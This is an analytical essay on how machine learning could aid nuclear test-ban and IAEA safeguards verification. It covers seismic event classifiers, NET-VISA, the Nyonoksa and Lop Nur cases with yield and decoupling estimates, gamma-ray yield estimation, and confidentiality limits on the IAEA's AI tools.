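Public seismic data suit a different task, because their labels usually give the cause of an event. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (Kassa and Dugda, 2025) used such data to sort events in the western United States into seven classes, including nuclear explosions, chemical explosions and several kinds of earthquake. The best model, a random forest, correctly classified 93.5% of the 138 test events.

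These figures are not comparable with the Israeli team's, though they look impressive beside them. Kassa and Dugda had only 460 events, and nuclear explosions were the largest class, with 160. The dataset also included 17 earthquakes that people had felt, 6 that did damage, and 4 collapses. The CTBTO's analysts see a very different mixture. Cohen and colleagues drew on about 718,000 reviewed events from 2004 to 2023, which include six known nuclear tests, or roughly one in 120,000.

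Because so few events are nuclear tests, the false-alarm rate matters more than accuracy. In Kassa and Dugda's results table, the model identified all 50 nuclear explosions in the test set and mistook none of the other 88 events for one. (Their text gives a precision of 86% for nuclear explosions, apparently because it swaps two rows of the table.) But a model with a long-run false-alarm rate of just over 3% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 88 events. At that false-alarm rate, the roughly 37,000 events that analysts review each year would produce more than 1,200 false alarms.

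The model may also have relied on where and when each event happened. The data include each event's latitude, longitude and date, and Kassa and Dugda do not say that they withheld these from the model. The United States carried out most of its underground tests at one site in Nevada, and stopped in 1992. A model could therefore identify many of them from place and date alone, but such a model would be useless for identifying a test somewhere new. Cohen and colleagues left location out to avoid a similar problem.

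Larger public collections exist. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) uses about 200,000 recordings of 70,000 events in the US Pacific Northwest. Earthquakes make up 90% of the labelled records, a more realistic balance, but the collection still has more than 15,000 examples of explosions. A small portion of the labels may be wrong, according to the study's preliminary analysis. The region has never had a nuclear test, so a model trained on this collection can learn to recognize quarry blasts but has no examples of nuclear explosions.

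### NET-VISA and the long road into use

The CTBTO has always had its own data, but it has been slow to make full use of machine learning. In March 2009 it held a workshop on the subject, which led to vDEC and the NET-VISA program. That same year, *Improved Automated Seismic Event Extraction Using Machine Learning* described classifiers that could identify false events in the CTBTO's automatic lists, using the analysts' reviewed bulletins as the standard. Cohen and colleagues took up essentially the same problem 17 years later.

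NET-VISA uses a statistical model of how events produce signals, including the chance that a station will miss an event. It searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations did and did not record, so it already treats a missing signal as evidence. It also learns from the analysts, because each week it updates its statistics from the latest 60 days of the LEB.

The IDC compared NET-VISA with the older Global Association program between July 2018 and July 2019. NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86% of the events that later appeared in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, against 70% for Global Association. It therefore missed fewer events, which matters because a filter cannot recover missed events. Its advantage on unwanted events was much smaller. About 53% of the events it proposed had no counterpart in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 56% for Global Association. Some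 of these were real events too weakly recorded to qualify, but there would still be many for a filter like the Israeli team's to remove. The filter would need retraining first, because NET-VISA's mistakes differ from those it was trained to recognize. Analysts have been reviewing NET-VISA's proposals since 2018, so suitable labels should be available.

NET-VISA took about seven years to go into operation. The IDC ran it on a year of old data, then had two analysts try it, and began producing a regular NET-VISA event list alongside the standard one in July 2017. All analysts started using it in January 2018, but only to look for extra events after they finished with the standard list. Member states did not approve it as the starting point for the review until 2025.

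There were technical reasons for caution. Global Association had detected every North Korean test, and a replacement had to do at least as well. NET-VISA also considers past earthquakes when judging whether an event is plausible, which raised the worry that it might dismiss an explosion in a quiet region. Its developers checked this with North Korea's test of February 2013. The unusual location lowered the score by 12.7 points, but the event still scored 821.5 because the evidence from the stations was so strong. A small explosion with only a few detections would have a much smaller margin. Some of NET-VISA's events also broke the IDC's rules on what counts as an event, and enforcing those rules lowered its performance by 5%.

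The CTBTO had access to the data and enough labels from the beginning, so a lack of either can't explain this delay. Developing the software took part of the time, and testing and approval took much of the rest. A more capable model would have to go through a similar process, which might take longer if analysts found its decisions harder to follow.

The CTBTO was still considering how to extend its use of machine learning at its science conference in Vienna in September 2025. A panel, CTBTO's *Machine Learning, Deep Learning and High-Performance Computing* (2025), was to discuss where machine learning could help with verification, what computing infrastructure it would need, and how to build it into the organization's software. In a keynote the same day, *ML, DL and HPC*, Burnaev (2025), an academic at the Russian university Skoltech, proposed using generative models to trace radioactive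 material to its source more quickly. Burnaev also suggested rebuilding a pipeline like NET-VISA's as a group of AI agents that continually adapt to new data. These suggestions did not commit the CTBTO to anything. Continual adaptation would also make approval harder, because member states would be accepting a system that might behave differently a few months later.

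## Missing data and faint signals: Russia in 2019 and Lop Nur in 2020

Cohen and colleagues assumed that monitoring station outages are unrelated to the event under study. Analysts were given a reason to doubt this in August 2019, when four of Russia's IMS radionuclide stations stopped sending data within five days of an explosion at a Russian naval test range.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa

The explosion took place on 8 August 2019 near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea. It killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, and radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said three seismic stations and one infrasound station had recorded an event at the same time. Few people suspected a nuclear test, but outsiders wanted to know what had exploded. The isotopes in the air could have helped identify it, because a running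 reactor produces short-lived isotopes that a simple radioactive heat source does not contain.

The two radionuclide stations nearest to the site, Dubna and Kirov, each about 900 kilometres away, stopped transmitting on 10 August. Two stations much further east, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The CTBTO said the operators at Dubna and Kirov had reported communication and network problems. On 20 August Zerbo announced that Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending their backlog of data.

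Radionuclide stations are usually reliable. If each one were down 4.5% of the time, as the network's 2024 average implies, and breakdowns were independent, the two nearest stations would both be down on about one day in 500. This makes an innocent explanation look unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a fault in a shared network could stop several stations at once.

Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, argued that the explosion was not the CTBTO's business and that any country's sharing of data from its national stations was voluntary. The second point has some legal basis, since the treaty's duties on host states are not binding until it enters into force. If sharing is voluntary, the network can lose data when other governments most want it.

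Some evidence came out anyway. Norway's radiation authority found a trace of radioactive iodine in air sampled near the Russian border between 9 and 12 August, but could not link it to the explosion. On 26 August Russia's weather service reported that samples from Severodvinsk contained short-lived isotopes, including strontium-91 and barium-140. Outside experts took these as a sign that a reactor had been involved. In October Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

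A better model could not have settled the matter from the data that reached Vienna. Weather models can estimate when a plume would have arrived at Dubna, but no program can work out which isotopes were in the air there without a measurement. Bilibino and Zalesovo did record data, but it arrived late, so the limit there was access. If a station stops measuring altogether, some of the evidence is lost permanently because short-lived isotopes decay. Strontium-91 has a half-life of under ten hours, so less than 1% of it would remain on an air filter after three days.

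### The allegation about Lop Nur

In the second case the sensors were working, but the signal was very weak. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, by then undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had disguised its testing, and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

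The CTBTO responded the same day with *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), which said that the IMS had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). In a further statement that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the IMS had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC, but said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

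### How small an explosion the network can identify

The two CTBTO statements are consistent because a station can detect an event that is too weak for anyone to identify. A station detects a signal when ground motion rises clearly above the background noise. Analysts usually need several stations to locate the event reliably, and to identify its cause they need signals clear enough to compare different types of wave.

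In his February statements, Floyd put the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. He described it first as the limit for detecting nuclear tests and then as the limit for identifying them, and the second description fits the events of June 2020 better. In October 2025, he had said that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with the later figure. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a global threshold of 100 tons, and a lower one in some regions.

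Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, a scale on which each whole unit means waves ten times as large. One standard formula, fitted to Soviet nuclear tests in hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan, is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀ *Y* is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27. That gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotons, or roughly 5 tons.

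This estimate is very uncertain. The formula comes mainly from much larger explosions, and below about 1 kiloton the size of the waves should be closer to proportional to the yield. Replacing 0.75 with 1 to allow for this raises the estimate to 20 tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is easy to make with a weak signal, would change either result by a factor of two or more. Different rock would also change it. Two experts' estimates fall in the same range. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, told Brumfiel that the event might correspond to tens of tons. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused it.

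The same formula gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold. An explosion of that size would produce waves about 30 times as large as those recorded in June 2020.

The US allegation also involves decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock as seismic waves. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, but the expected factor in rock like that at Lop Nur was only 20 to 40. The report added that a state could not be sure in advance how much of the signal decoupling would hide. The table applies those factors to the two estimates.

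| Formula | Yield without decoupling | Reduced by a factor of 20 | Reduced by a factor of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 tons | 110 tons | 220 tons |
| Adjusted for small explosions | 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons |

The same signal could therefore come from a blast of a few tons or a nuclear test of several hundred tons. Analysts cannot tell which without knowing whether there was a cavity, and they cannot determine that from the magnitude. The higher figures match DiNanno's reference to hundreds of tons, but they do not independently support the allegation, because they assume that the event was a decoupled explosion.

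### Explosion or earthquake

An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces mostly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to help tell explosions from earthquakes. NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region with strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded the signal. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

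The number of stations matters because an earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others. A single station may lie in a direction where the shear waves are weak, which makes the earthquake look like an explosion. With several stations around the source, analysts can see whether the waves vary with direction.

A larger event close to the Lop Nur test site was easier to identify because its signal was stronger. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) reports that recordings of this magnitude 4.8 event from across central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Its waves were more than 100 times as large as those from the June 2020 event.

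The location is also uncertain. The Makanchi station in Kazakhstan has a group of sensors, so analysts can estimate a signal's direction from the order in which it reaches them. They can estimate its distance from the delay between the compressional and shear waves. At 720 kilometres, an error of three degrees in direction moves the estimated source by almost 40 kilometres. The coordinates that Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, but this may reflect the difficulty of locating them more than their true positions. NORSAR could not fix the location precisely either.

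The two signals 12 seconds apart could be an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it left, or a pair of small earthquakes. In posts reproduced by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the seismologist Steven Gibbons pointed out that the signal labelled as the explosion in one plot came about ten seconds after another signal from a similar direction. If that label is right, the earlier signal cannot be the collapse of the explosion's cavity. Gibbons had not yet published a conclusion.

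Governments have misread weak signals before. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, notes that the CIA at first mistook a 1997 earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. It also suggests that China might have conducted a large conventional explosion or an experiment that the test ban permits.

### Whether a better model would have settled it

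Better software can find more small events in old recordings. The IDC's standard detector flags sudden rises in energy. A more sensitive method, waveform cross-correlation, searches for signals with the same shape as those from a known past event nearby. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) applied this method to IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 past events as templates to search a large area around Lop Nur.

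The IDC's reviewed bulletin listed one event in that area over the three days, a magnitude 3.87 event more than an hour after the alleged test. Kitov's program found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and thought most came from mining and other industrial work because 20 of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00. The alleged test also falls within those hours. Kitov worked without its exact time, and no analyst had checked the automatic results, so one of the 30 might be the disputed signal.

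The exercise confirms that the regular bulletin misses many small events. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete in this region only above about magnitude 4. But finding an event is easier than identifying its cause, and a sensitive search also turns up more mine blasts and small earthquakes for analysts to rule out.

A stronger model could study the whole recording from Makanchi and compare it with thousands of small events in the region. That might change the estimated odds that the event was an explosion, perhaps by a useful amount. The model could not reconstruct the waves that traveled in directions where no available station recorded them, or show whether an explosion was chemical or nuclear. Lori Dengler, a geologist, guessed in a newspaper column posted by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) that AI was one reason the case had resurfaced. Her guess is unconfirmed, since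 Yeaw said only that he had looked at additional data, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Developers also lack recordings of decoupled explosions to train on. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the blast as an imitation of a decoupled test. Experiments like this produce recordings whose labels are certain to be correct, though a model trained on them may do worse in a place with different rock. They also cannot supply data from a second or third station for the June 2020 event.

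Seismic recordings from several directions might well show whether the source of the 2020 Lop Nur signals was an earthquake, and some probably exist. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant recordings and that others should encourage China to point them out. But China would have a strong reason to withhold any that indicated an explosion. The United States might also question whether recordings that indicated an earthquake were genuine, since a national network may not sign its data digitally as IMS stations do.

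The United States may also be holding evidence back. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. According to *Science*, intercepted conversations, pictures of equipment and air samples taken by aircraft might expose a small test. Analysts outside government have turned to satellite pictures. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, uses them to assess the US claims, but an experiment in a finished tunnel may leave the surface unchanged.

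An inspection would be the most direct test of the claim. Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and in how well the ground conducts electricity. The treaty provides for inspections, but states can request them only once it is in force. The CTBTO has prepared a full practice inspection in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014. Some of the evidence at Lop Nur has probably weakened since 2020.

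### Estimating the yield of a very small test

Verifying still smaller experiments requires a different method. Nuclear-armed states blow up small amounts of plutonium with conventional explosives inside sealed steel vessels underground. Under the usual reading of the CTBT, these experiments are legal if they are subcritical, meaning that no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. A prohibited test might release only as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, 1/500,000 of the CTBTO's detection threshold, so no seismic network could distinguish it from a legal experiment.

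De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues propose measuring the vessel afterwards. Fission leaves radioactive products mixed with the remaining plutonium, and some of their gamma rays pass through the steel. Each isotope emits rays at particular energies, so a detector outside can compare a fission product with plutonium-239. In simplified form, the ratio is

*R* = *c* × *S* × *D* × (*r* + *kY* / *M*).

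Here *Y* is the yield, *M* is the mass of plutonium-239, and *r* accounts for fission products present before the test. *S* corrects for shielding and *D* for radioactive decay since the test, while *c* and *k* are known nuclear constants. A higher yield raises the ratio, but so does a smaller mass of plutonium, and inspectors may not know the mass, the shielding or the date of the test. A model that examines many ratios together can partly separate these effects.

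The team had no measurements from real tests, so it used simulated ones. It combined 1,000 yields with different dates, vessel thicknesses, amounts of plutonium and measuring times to produce 6.6 million cases. It then made ten versions of each case with random noise, for a total of 66 million. From each simulated measurement, the team calculated up to 82 ratios. It compared six machine-learning methods. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, did best.

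For measurements taken a month to a year after a test, the model's yield estimates were off by 12.4% on average. With a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT, the model correctly classified tests as over or under the limit more than 95% of the time, even when yields were only 100 grams above or below it. Most errors occurred close to the limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the model wrongly flagged 13% of 9-kilogram tests and missed 2% of 13-kilogram ones.

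These results may overstate how well the method works. The team tested the model on cases from the same simulator that produced its training data, and many of them would have closely resembled training cases. It also excluded measurements in which the plutonium signal was undetectable, which removed a quarter of the cases with the least plutonium. When the team trained the model on a narrow range of conditions and tested it on a wider one, performance fell sharply. Performance could also fall on a real vessel that differed from the simulated ones. The team therefore recommends training on broad ranges of conditions, and suggests adapting the model if even a few real measurements become available.

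Simulation removes much of the need for secret training data, and the team has published 13.2 million of its simulated cases. Inspectors would still need physical access. The simulated detector stands 20 centimetres from the vessel, and most of the results assume that it stays there for 24 hours. The host state would have to bring inspectors to the right vessel and let them leave the detector in place. It might also have to reveal how much plutonium it had used, since this improves the estimates at higher yields. Even with such access, the method would not have settled the Lop Nur dispute, because the alleged test had a yield well above 100 kilograms, the top of the study's main range.

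The legal standard is also hard to verify because it depends on whether a chain reaction sustained itself, not on how much energy it released. According to the study, a yield above a few tens of grams rules out a subcritical experiment, but a lower yield may not settle the question by itself. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a limit on yield would be easier to verify. During the treaty negotiations, the United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain proposed 45 kilograms, before governments settled on zero. Governments that returned to a yield limit would have to permit some very small nuclear explosions in exchange for a rule that inspectors could check.

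## Confidential safeguards information and the IAEA's own use of AI

A government that has signed the test-ban treaty can get every recording the CTBTO holds. The IAEA, which has safeguards agreements with 191 states, shares far less. Governments don't normally see its inspection records from other countries, and companies and researchers don't see them at all. Access rules determine what outside AI developers can build. The agency's own staff already have the data, so most limits on their use of AI have other causes.

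### What the agency collects

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them, and inspectors check the reports against their own counts and measurements. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to work out how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant, and how accurate that figure is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

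The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is about 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Neither a better AI model nor wider access to the accounts would remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the instruments' limited precision. The model agreement therefore adds seals and cameras to complement the accounts.

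In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Some samples are nuclear material, which laboratories analyse to check a state's accounts. Others are environmental, such as dust wiped from a surface, and may contain traces of undeclared work.

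The agency also uses open sources and tips from governments. Article VIII.A of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, asks members to supply information they think would be helpful. Parada and colleagues note that some investigations of undeclared nuclear activities began with information from third parties, which the agency checks before relying on.

### Who may see the information

Three legal texts protect this material. Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the director general and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their work. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model agreement goes further by barring the agency from passing what it learns through safeguards to "any State, organization or person", whether or not the information is secret. The agency may share this information only with its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member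 states, and with staff who need it for their safeguards duties, and only to the extent that the agency's work requires.

The third text, Article 15 of the 1997 Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for suspected breaches. Iran quoted this wording from its own protocol in *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter the IAEA circulated at Iran's request.

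The Board adopted the IAEA's internal confidentiality regime in two steps in 1997. Staff classify each piece of information and can open only what they need to know. Their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave, so a former inspector who joins an AI company may not take camera footage or use confidential knowledge for private gain.

| Who | What they may see | Likely effect on AI development (inference) |
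|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | What their safeguards duties require | They can train models on confidential data, but need a reason to pool records from many states. |
| Board of Governors | Specific information about safeguards in a state, as far as the agency's work requires | Members can question a finding but have no general right to the raw data. |
| The inspected state and its plant operators | Their own records | They can let a developer use them. |
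| Other states, companies and researchers | What the agency publishes, including summaries of nuclear material if the Board and the states concerned agree | They cannot train models on the agency's inspection data. |

Some safeguards information never reaches the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Under paragraph 8 of the IAEA's model agreement, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises. The US civilian nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a procedure for companies that do not want such information physically sent to the IAEA. The minimum rule would also make it hard for the IAEA to demand extra data just to train a better model.

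States have practical reasons to want these protections, since detailed plant information could help a competitor, a would-be bomb maker or a military planner. In its 2021 letter, Iran recalled complaining in 2005 that restricted reports had reached Western media before the Board met, and that details could expose its facilities to armed attack. Iran was in a long dispute with the agency, so its account of the leaks calls for some caution. But even states with nothing to hide may withhold information if they expect leaks.

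Some restrictions may be unnecessary. McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that the agency kept some documents closed in Vienna even though copies were open in American and British archives. Opening such old documents would help historians more than AI developers, but it would do little harm to confidentiality where copies are already public.

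### Cloud services and chatbots

The most capable AI models usually run on their developers' computers, and customers send data to them over the internet. A developer or cloud company is an "organization" in the ordinary sense of the word, which paragraph 5 uses, so uploading confidential footage would probably count as communicating it. A suitable contract or encryption might change that, but the agency's most sensitive information is on a network with no internet connection.

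The agency can still run a model on its own premises. Its Department of Safeguards has introduced a chatbot that runs offline there, according to the IAEA director general's yearly report to member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The chatbot uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and the report describes its role as administrative support.

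An offline chatbot can still break the need-to-know rule. If developers trained it further on confidential files from 50 countries, any user might be able to extract details about a country they have no reason to study. Retrieval-augmented generation makes this easier to prevent. The documents stay in a separate database, the software finds passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from them. The IAEA could make the software search only the files that each user may open. Experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 favoured the method for other reasons. According to the agency's summary, it provides references to the source documents, while further training takes a lot of resources and needs regular updates.

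### Reviewing camera footage

The agency uses cameras to monitor places such as the ponds where plants store used reactor fuel. Inspectors review the pictures for movements that the operator did not declare. If each of 1,400 cameras took one picture every ten minutes, the agency would have about 74 million pictures a year, nearly all of them showing nothing of interest.

At a workshop in January 2020, the IAEA was already asking how to use AI in surveillance. By mid-2025 it had authorized deep-learning software, which learns to recognize objects from example pictures, at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA describes the saving in inspectors' time as "substantial" but gives no figure. The Joint Research Centre's tool spared inspectors nearly all of their close manual review, which gives some idea of the possible saving.

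The agency also needs to measure how often the software misses a real movement, which is harder than measuring the time it saves. This should still be simpler to test than the detection of nuclear explosions, because the software only has to detect that a fuel container has moved. An inspector can then check whether the operator declared the movement. Declared and undeclared movements look much the same on camera, so ordinary plant operations provide plenty of examples for testing. The agency could also ask a cooperative operator to stage movements at night or partly out of view.

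A second algorithm, which the European Commission is helping to add, could reduce misses. If each algorithm missed 5% of movements and their errors were independent, only 0.25% of movements would be missed by both. In practice, poor light or a blocked view would probably affect both, so the improvement would be smaller. Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms from both algorithms.

More access to surveillance images would do little for the IAEA. Its surveillance and monitoring equipment was available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025, and its staff are already allowed to use the images. A more capable model could help considerably if few-shot learning let it work in a new plant, but no model would help where a state has disconnected the cameras, as Iran has done.

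### Sorting open sources

Scientific papers, news reports, government records and trade databases can show that a state's nuclear work goes beyond what it has declared. The agency's Open-Source Information System collects such material from the web every day, and analysts review and tag it. Parada and colleagues describe a prototype that ranked new documents by relevance and assigned them to stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing. *Extracting the Signal from the Noise* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project that applied newer language-processing methods.

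These methods address a weakness of ordinary searches, which find only documents that contain the analyst's terms. A paper about separating isotopes for medicine might never use the word "enrichment" but still describe equipment that could enrich uranium. A language model can detect the connection from the meaning of the text. The IAEA reports that tools that help analysts decide what to read first have improved efficiency and effectiveness, but again gives no figures. A useful figure would be the share of important documents that the tools rank too low for anyone to read.

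The documents are public, so an outside company could build a similar tool, but without the agency's tags, which record years of expert judgements about what matters. Publishing the tags would reveal which laboratories and purchases had attracted the agency's attention, and a state with a secret programme could use that information to hide its work better.

Analysts' questions to an outside chatbot raise the same concern. An analyst who asks about one laboratory's purchases of vacuum pumps tells the chatbot's operator which laboratory looks suspicious. The agency may therefore have to process even public documents on its own computers.

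A better model would probably help most with open sources, since the evidence is plentiful and much of it goes unread. But false evidence is also growing, because generative AI makes fake documents and pictures easier to produce, and a model that reads more of the web will find more of them. Analysts still need to trace an important claim to its origin before treating it as evidence.

### Comparing satellite images

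Change-detection software compares each pixel or object in one satellite image with the same pixel or object in a later one. It can pick out a new building or mine, which analysts then compare with the state's declaration. Images can also show whether a plant is running, for instance from the vapour above its cooling towers. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) lists change detection among the AI methods that the agency is developing.

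Many differences between two satellite images are unimportant, such as moving shadows, trees losing their leaves, or a change in camera angle. The 2025 workshop recommended that the IAEA build its own test sets for satellite analysis. This is sensible, because a model that counts cars well in a public test set may do badly at recognizing a new ventilation shaft.

The agency's image purchases suggest that its analysts are less short of help with these images than with camera footage. The agency acquired 2,800 images in 2025, almost 60% more than in 2023 but still only about 11 per working day. Experts can look at that many, although a detailed study of one image may take hours. The total is also only about 15 images a year for each state with a safeguards agreement, so a state could put up a building in a remote area that none of them covers.

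More imagery would therefore make a better model more useful. Analysts could use software to scan large areas in cheaper, less detailed images and find where to buy sharper ones. The agency has begun to widen its coverage with satellites that return to the same place often, radar that works through cloud, and a service that lets analysts choose images from a provider's online catalogue. But the provider may be able to see which sites the agency is studying through the catalogue.

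### Matching particles

A single particle of uranium can show whether the uranium has been enriched, because enrichment changes the proportions of its isotopes. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude also describe software that automatically compares particles from environmental samples with a global sample database. A close match might suggest that material found in one country came from a plant in another, or that two sites belong to the same programme.

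Searching a large database also produces matches by chance. If the database held 50,000 particles and an unrelated particle had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking like a match, each search would return about five false matches. Developers could reduce that number with a better way of comparing particles, but if two plants make material with the same composition, the software can't tell their particles apart. Further measurements might help. The agency's laboratory is developing a way to estimate a uranium particle's age, which could distinguish old material from new.

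Outsiders could not build a comparable database. They can study the chemistry of uranium and write matching software, but they have no inspectors to collect dust inside nuclear plants around the world. Access therefore limits them much more here than it does with satellite images, which anyone with enough money can usually buy.

Confidentiality could also cause problems after the agency finds a match. Suppose a particle from country A matches one from country B. Country A would want to see the evidence, but paragraph 5 bars the agency from showing it country B's data. The agency could show country A the measurements from country A's own site and ask for an explanation. If the comparison was the main evidence, however, country A would have to trust a result it could not check.

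### What the 2025 workshop saw as the limits

The experts at the January 2025 workshop found several obstacles inside the agency. The IAEA's summary advises staff to improve the quality of their data and connect their IT systems, so that AI can use all the information the agency holds. A model that reads declarations cannot detect a conflict with camera records if the records are in another system under a different site name. The agency has legal access to both, so changing the access rules would not help.

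The summary also lists information security and limited IT resources. Keeping data in-house requires the agency to buy and maintain its own computers, which is one reason the experts recommended small models built for particular tasks. They also thought such models were easier to understand and sometimes more accurate.

Some of the workshop's judgements about AI are out of date. Its summary states that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", which was debatable at the time and is hard to defend now that AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures, with computers checking every step. Current models can also carry out long software projects, so they could help write the code to connect the agency's databases. Models that anyone can download and run offline are some months behind the best, but they are far ahead of what was available when the workshop took place. The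 agency therefore loses less capability by staying offline than the workshop's advice might suggest, provided it can afford the hardware.

The warning about false outputs has held up better. The summary describes "hallucinations", plausible but wrong answers, as currently inevitable in generative AI. Newer models make fewer of these errors on many tasks but have not eliminated them. Success in mathematics is also an imperfect guide to performance in safeguards, because a computer can check a proof, while checking a theory about why a fuel container moved requires another record or an inspection.

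The workshop's insistence that people draw the conclusions does not depend on how well AI reasons. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Board decides, based on a report from the director general, whether the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. A government facing such a finding will want officials to explain the evidence and answer for their judgement. A stronger model could prepare the analysis, but governments would have to decide to give it a larger role.

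By November 2026 the agency's attention had moved towards managing tools already in use. Around 1,000 people attended its safeguards symposium in Vienna that month, the first since 2022. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* included sessions on deploying AI, integrating data, overseeing AI tools throughout their working lives, and managing technologies, including AI, that could undermine safeguards. AI tools need continued oversight because a model that analyses camera images and passed its tests in 2025 may become less accurate when an operator changes the lighting or introduces a new type of fuel container.

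### What outsiders can build

The IAEA can share its unclassified information more freely. In December 2025, it signed an agreement in Vienna with Atomic Canyon, a Californian AI company. The agreement aims to make this information, including publications, easier to use, and to spread AI tools trained on the agency's information and data sets, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Atomic Canyon had already trained a search system on millions of pages from the NRC, mainly to help companies with regulatory paperwork.

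The agreement covers the use of nuclear information in general, and its reported terms do not give access to confidential inspection data. A model trained on the agency's publications could learn the vocabulary of reactors and enrichment, which would be useful for sorting open sources. Its training data would not include images from a particular storage pond, so it would not learn what unusual activity there looks like.

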